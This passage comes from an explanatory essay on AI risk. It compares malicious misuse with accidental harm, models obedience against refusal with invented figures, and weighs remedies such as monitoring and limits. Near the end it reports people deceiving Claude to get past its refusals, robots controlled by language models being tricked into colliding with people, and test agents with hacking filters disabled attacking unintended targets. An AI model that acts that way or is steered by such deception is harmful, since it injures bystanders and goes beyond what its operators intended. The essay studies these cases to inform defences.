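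This could affect whole societies as well as individual crimes. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and governments need people's work, thought and consent. If AI could replace these, strikes and votes might lose some of their force. In *Embodied AI*, a paper on the risks from AI that controls robots and other machines, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn that the owners of capable robots would depend less on workers, and that the resulting concentration of power might make a coup easier.

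The usual reply is that criminals can still use a machine that sometimes fails to obey, and that those failures can also hurt people.

Some invented figures show when each argument is right. Suppose that people use a system 10,000 times, and 1 per cent of the users are malicious. A malicious use does harm whenever the system obeys. An innocent use does harm in one out of every 20 cases in which the system disobeys. If r is the chance that it obeys, the expected number of harms is

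100 × r + 9,900 × (1 − r) × 0.05

The last column counts each malicious harm as ten times as bad as an accident.

| How often the system obeys | Malicious harms | Accidents | Total | Total if malicious harms are ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 49.5 | 139.5 | 949.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 5 | 104 | 995 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

A more obedient system is safer if all harms are equally bad, but more dangerous if malicious harms are much worse, as the argument from obedience implies. Even then, unreliability gives very little protection. The system would have to disobey 99 times out of 100 to halve the harm in the last column, and nobody would want to use a system like that.

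Refusing harmful requests in particular would be far more effective. If the system refused four out of five malicious users and otherwise obeyed 99 per cent of the time, the total in the last column would fall from 995 to about 203. So the best answer to the argument from obedience is to build systems that work reliably for honest users but don't help malicious ones.

However, this requires the system to tell the two apart, which Claude failed to do when the spies lied to it. Somebody also has to decide what the system should refuse, and a government that trains its own model can leave out the refusals. A system that overrules its users may be wrong, and people who fear disobedient machines may therefore worry about refusals too.

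### Remedies for each danger and for both

Some measures work against only one kind of harm:

| Measure | Against intended harm | Against unintended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who may use the system | Keeps some criminals out | Helps only if it also excludes untrained users |
| Punishing misuse | Deters people whom the police can catch | Does nothing about honest mistakes |
| Testing for errors | May make the system more useful to criminals | Finds faults in the conditions tested |
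| Requiring a person's approval | Useless if that person is the criminal | Helps if they have the time and knowledge to object |
| Limiting what the system can reach or do | Reduces what a criminal can do with it | Reduces the damage from an error |
| Monitoring its use | Can reveal an attack in progress | Can reveal a malfunction in progress |

The last two measures help with both kinds of harm because they work regardless of why the system is doing something harmful. A delivery robot that cannot move faster than walking pace is less dangerous if its software fails or if someone takes control of it. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have tricked robots controlled by language models into carrying out harmful tasks, such as deliberately colliding with people. Monitoring let Anthropic discover the spies and close their accounts, and better monitoring could have stopped the 2026 break-ins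 during testing much sooner.

Limits work best when designers rather than users control them, because a user who wants to kill someone will remove a speed limit that is only a menu setting.

Saeri and colleagues argue that developers can reduce many risks at once by improving the model itself, protecting it from theft, and filtering its inputs and outputs. The experts they surveyed considered governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing the risks. They expected pragmatic measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points, and from AI with conflicting goals by 8 points. But the survey did not specify the measures, so its results don't show which ones would work.

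Restricting access has its own drawbacks. One of the experts, writing about discrimination by AI, compared general-purpose AI to a knife. If manufacturers were more responsible than users for knife crime, the expert wrote, they would make blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs. Letting only a few trusted organisations use the most capable systems could also concentrate power, which the experts considered one of the greatest risks.

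Laws can cover both kinds of harm if they punish negligence as well as malice. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification for AI-controlled machines, and clearer rules about who pays when one hurts somebody. A manufacturer might then have to pay both for accidents and for leaving a machine easy to hijack.

There is little evidence that worrying about one kind of harm makes people ignore the other. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not compare malicious with accidental harm, and the results may not apply to government budgets, where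 money spent on one risk leaves less for others.

Testing for malicious use can also cause harm that nobody intended. Testers at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the filters against hacking to measure the risk from malicious users, and the agents they were testing then attacked people nobody had meant to target.
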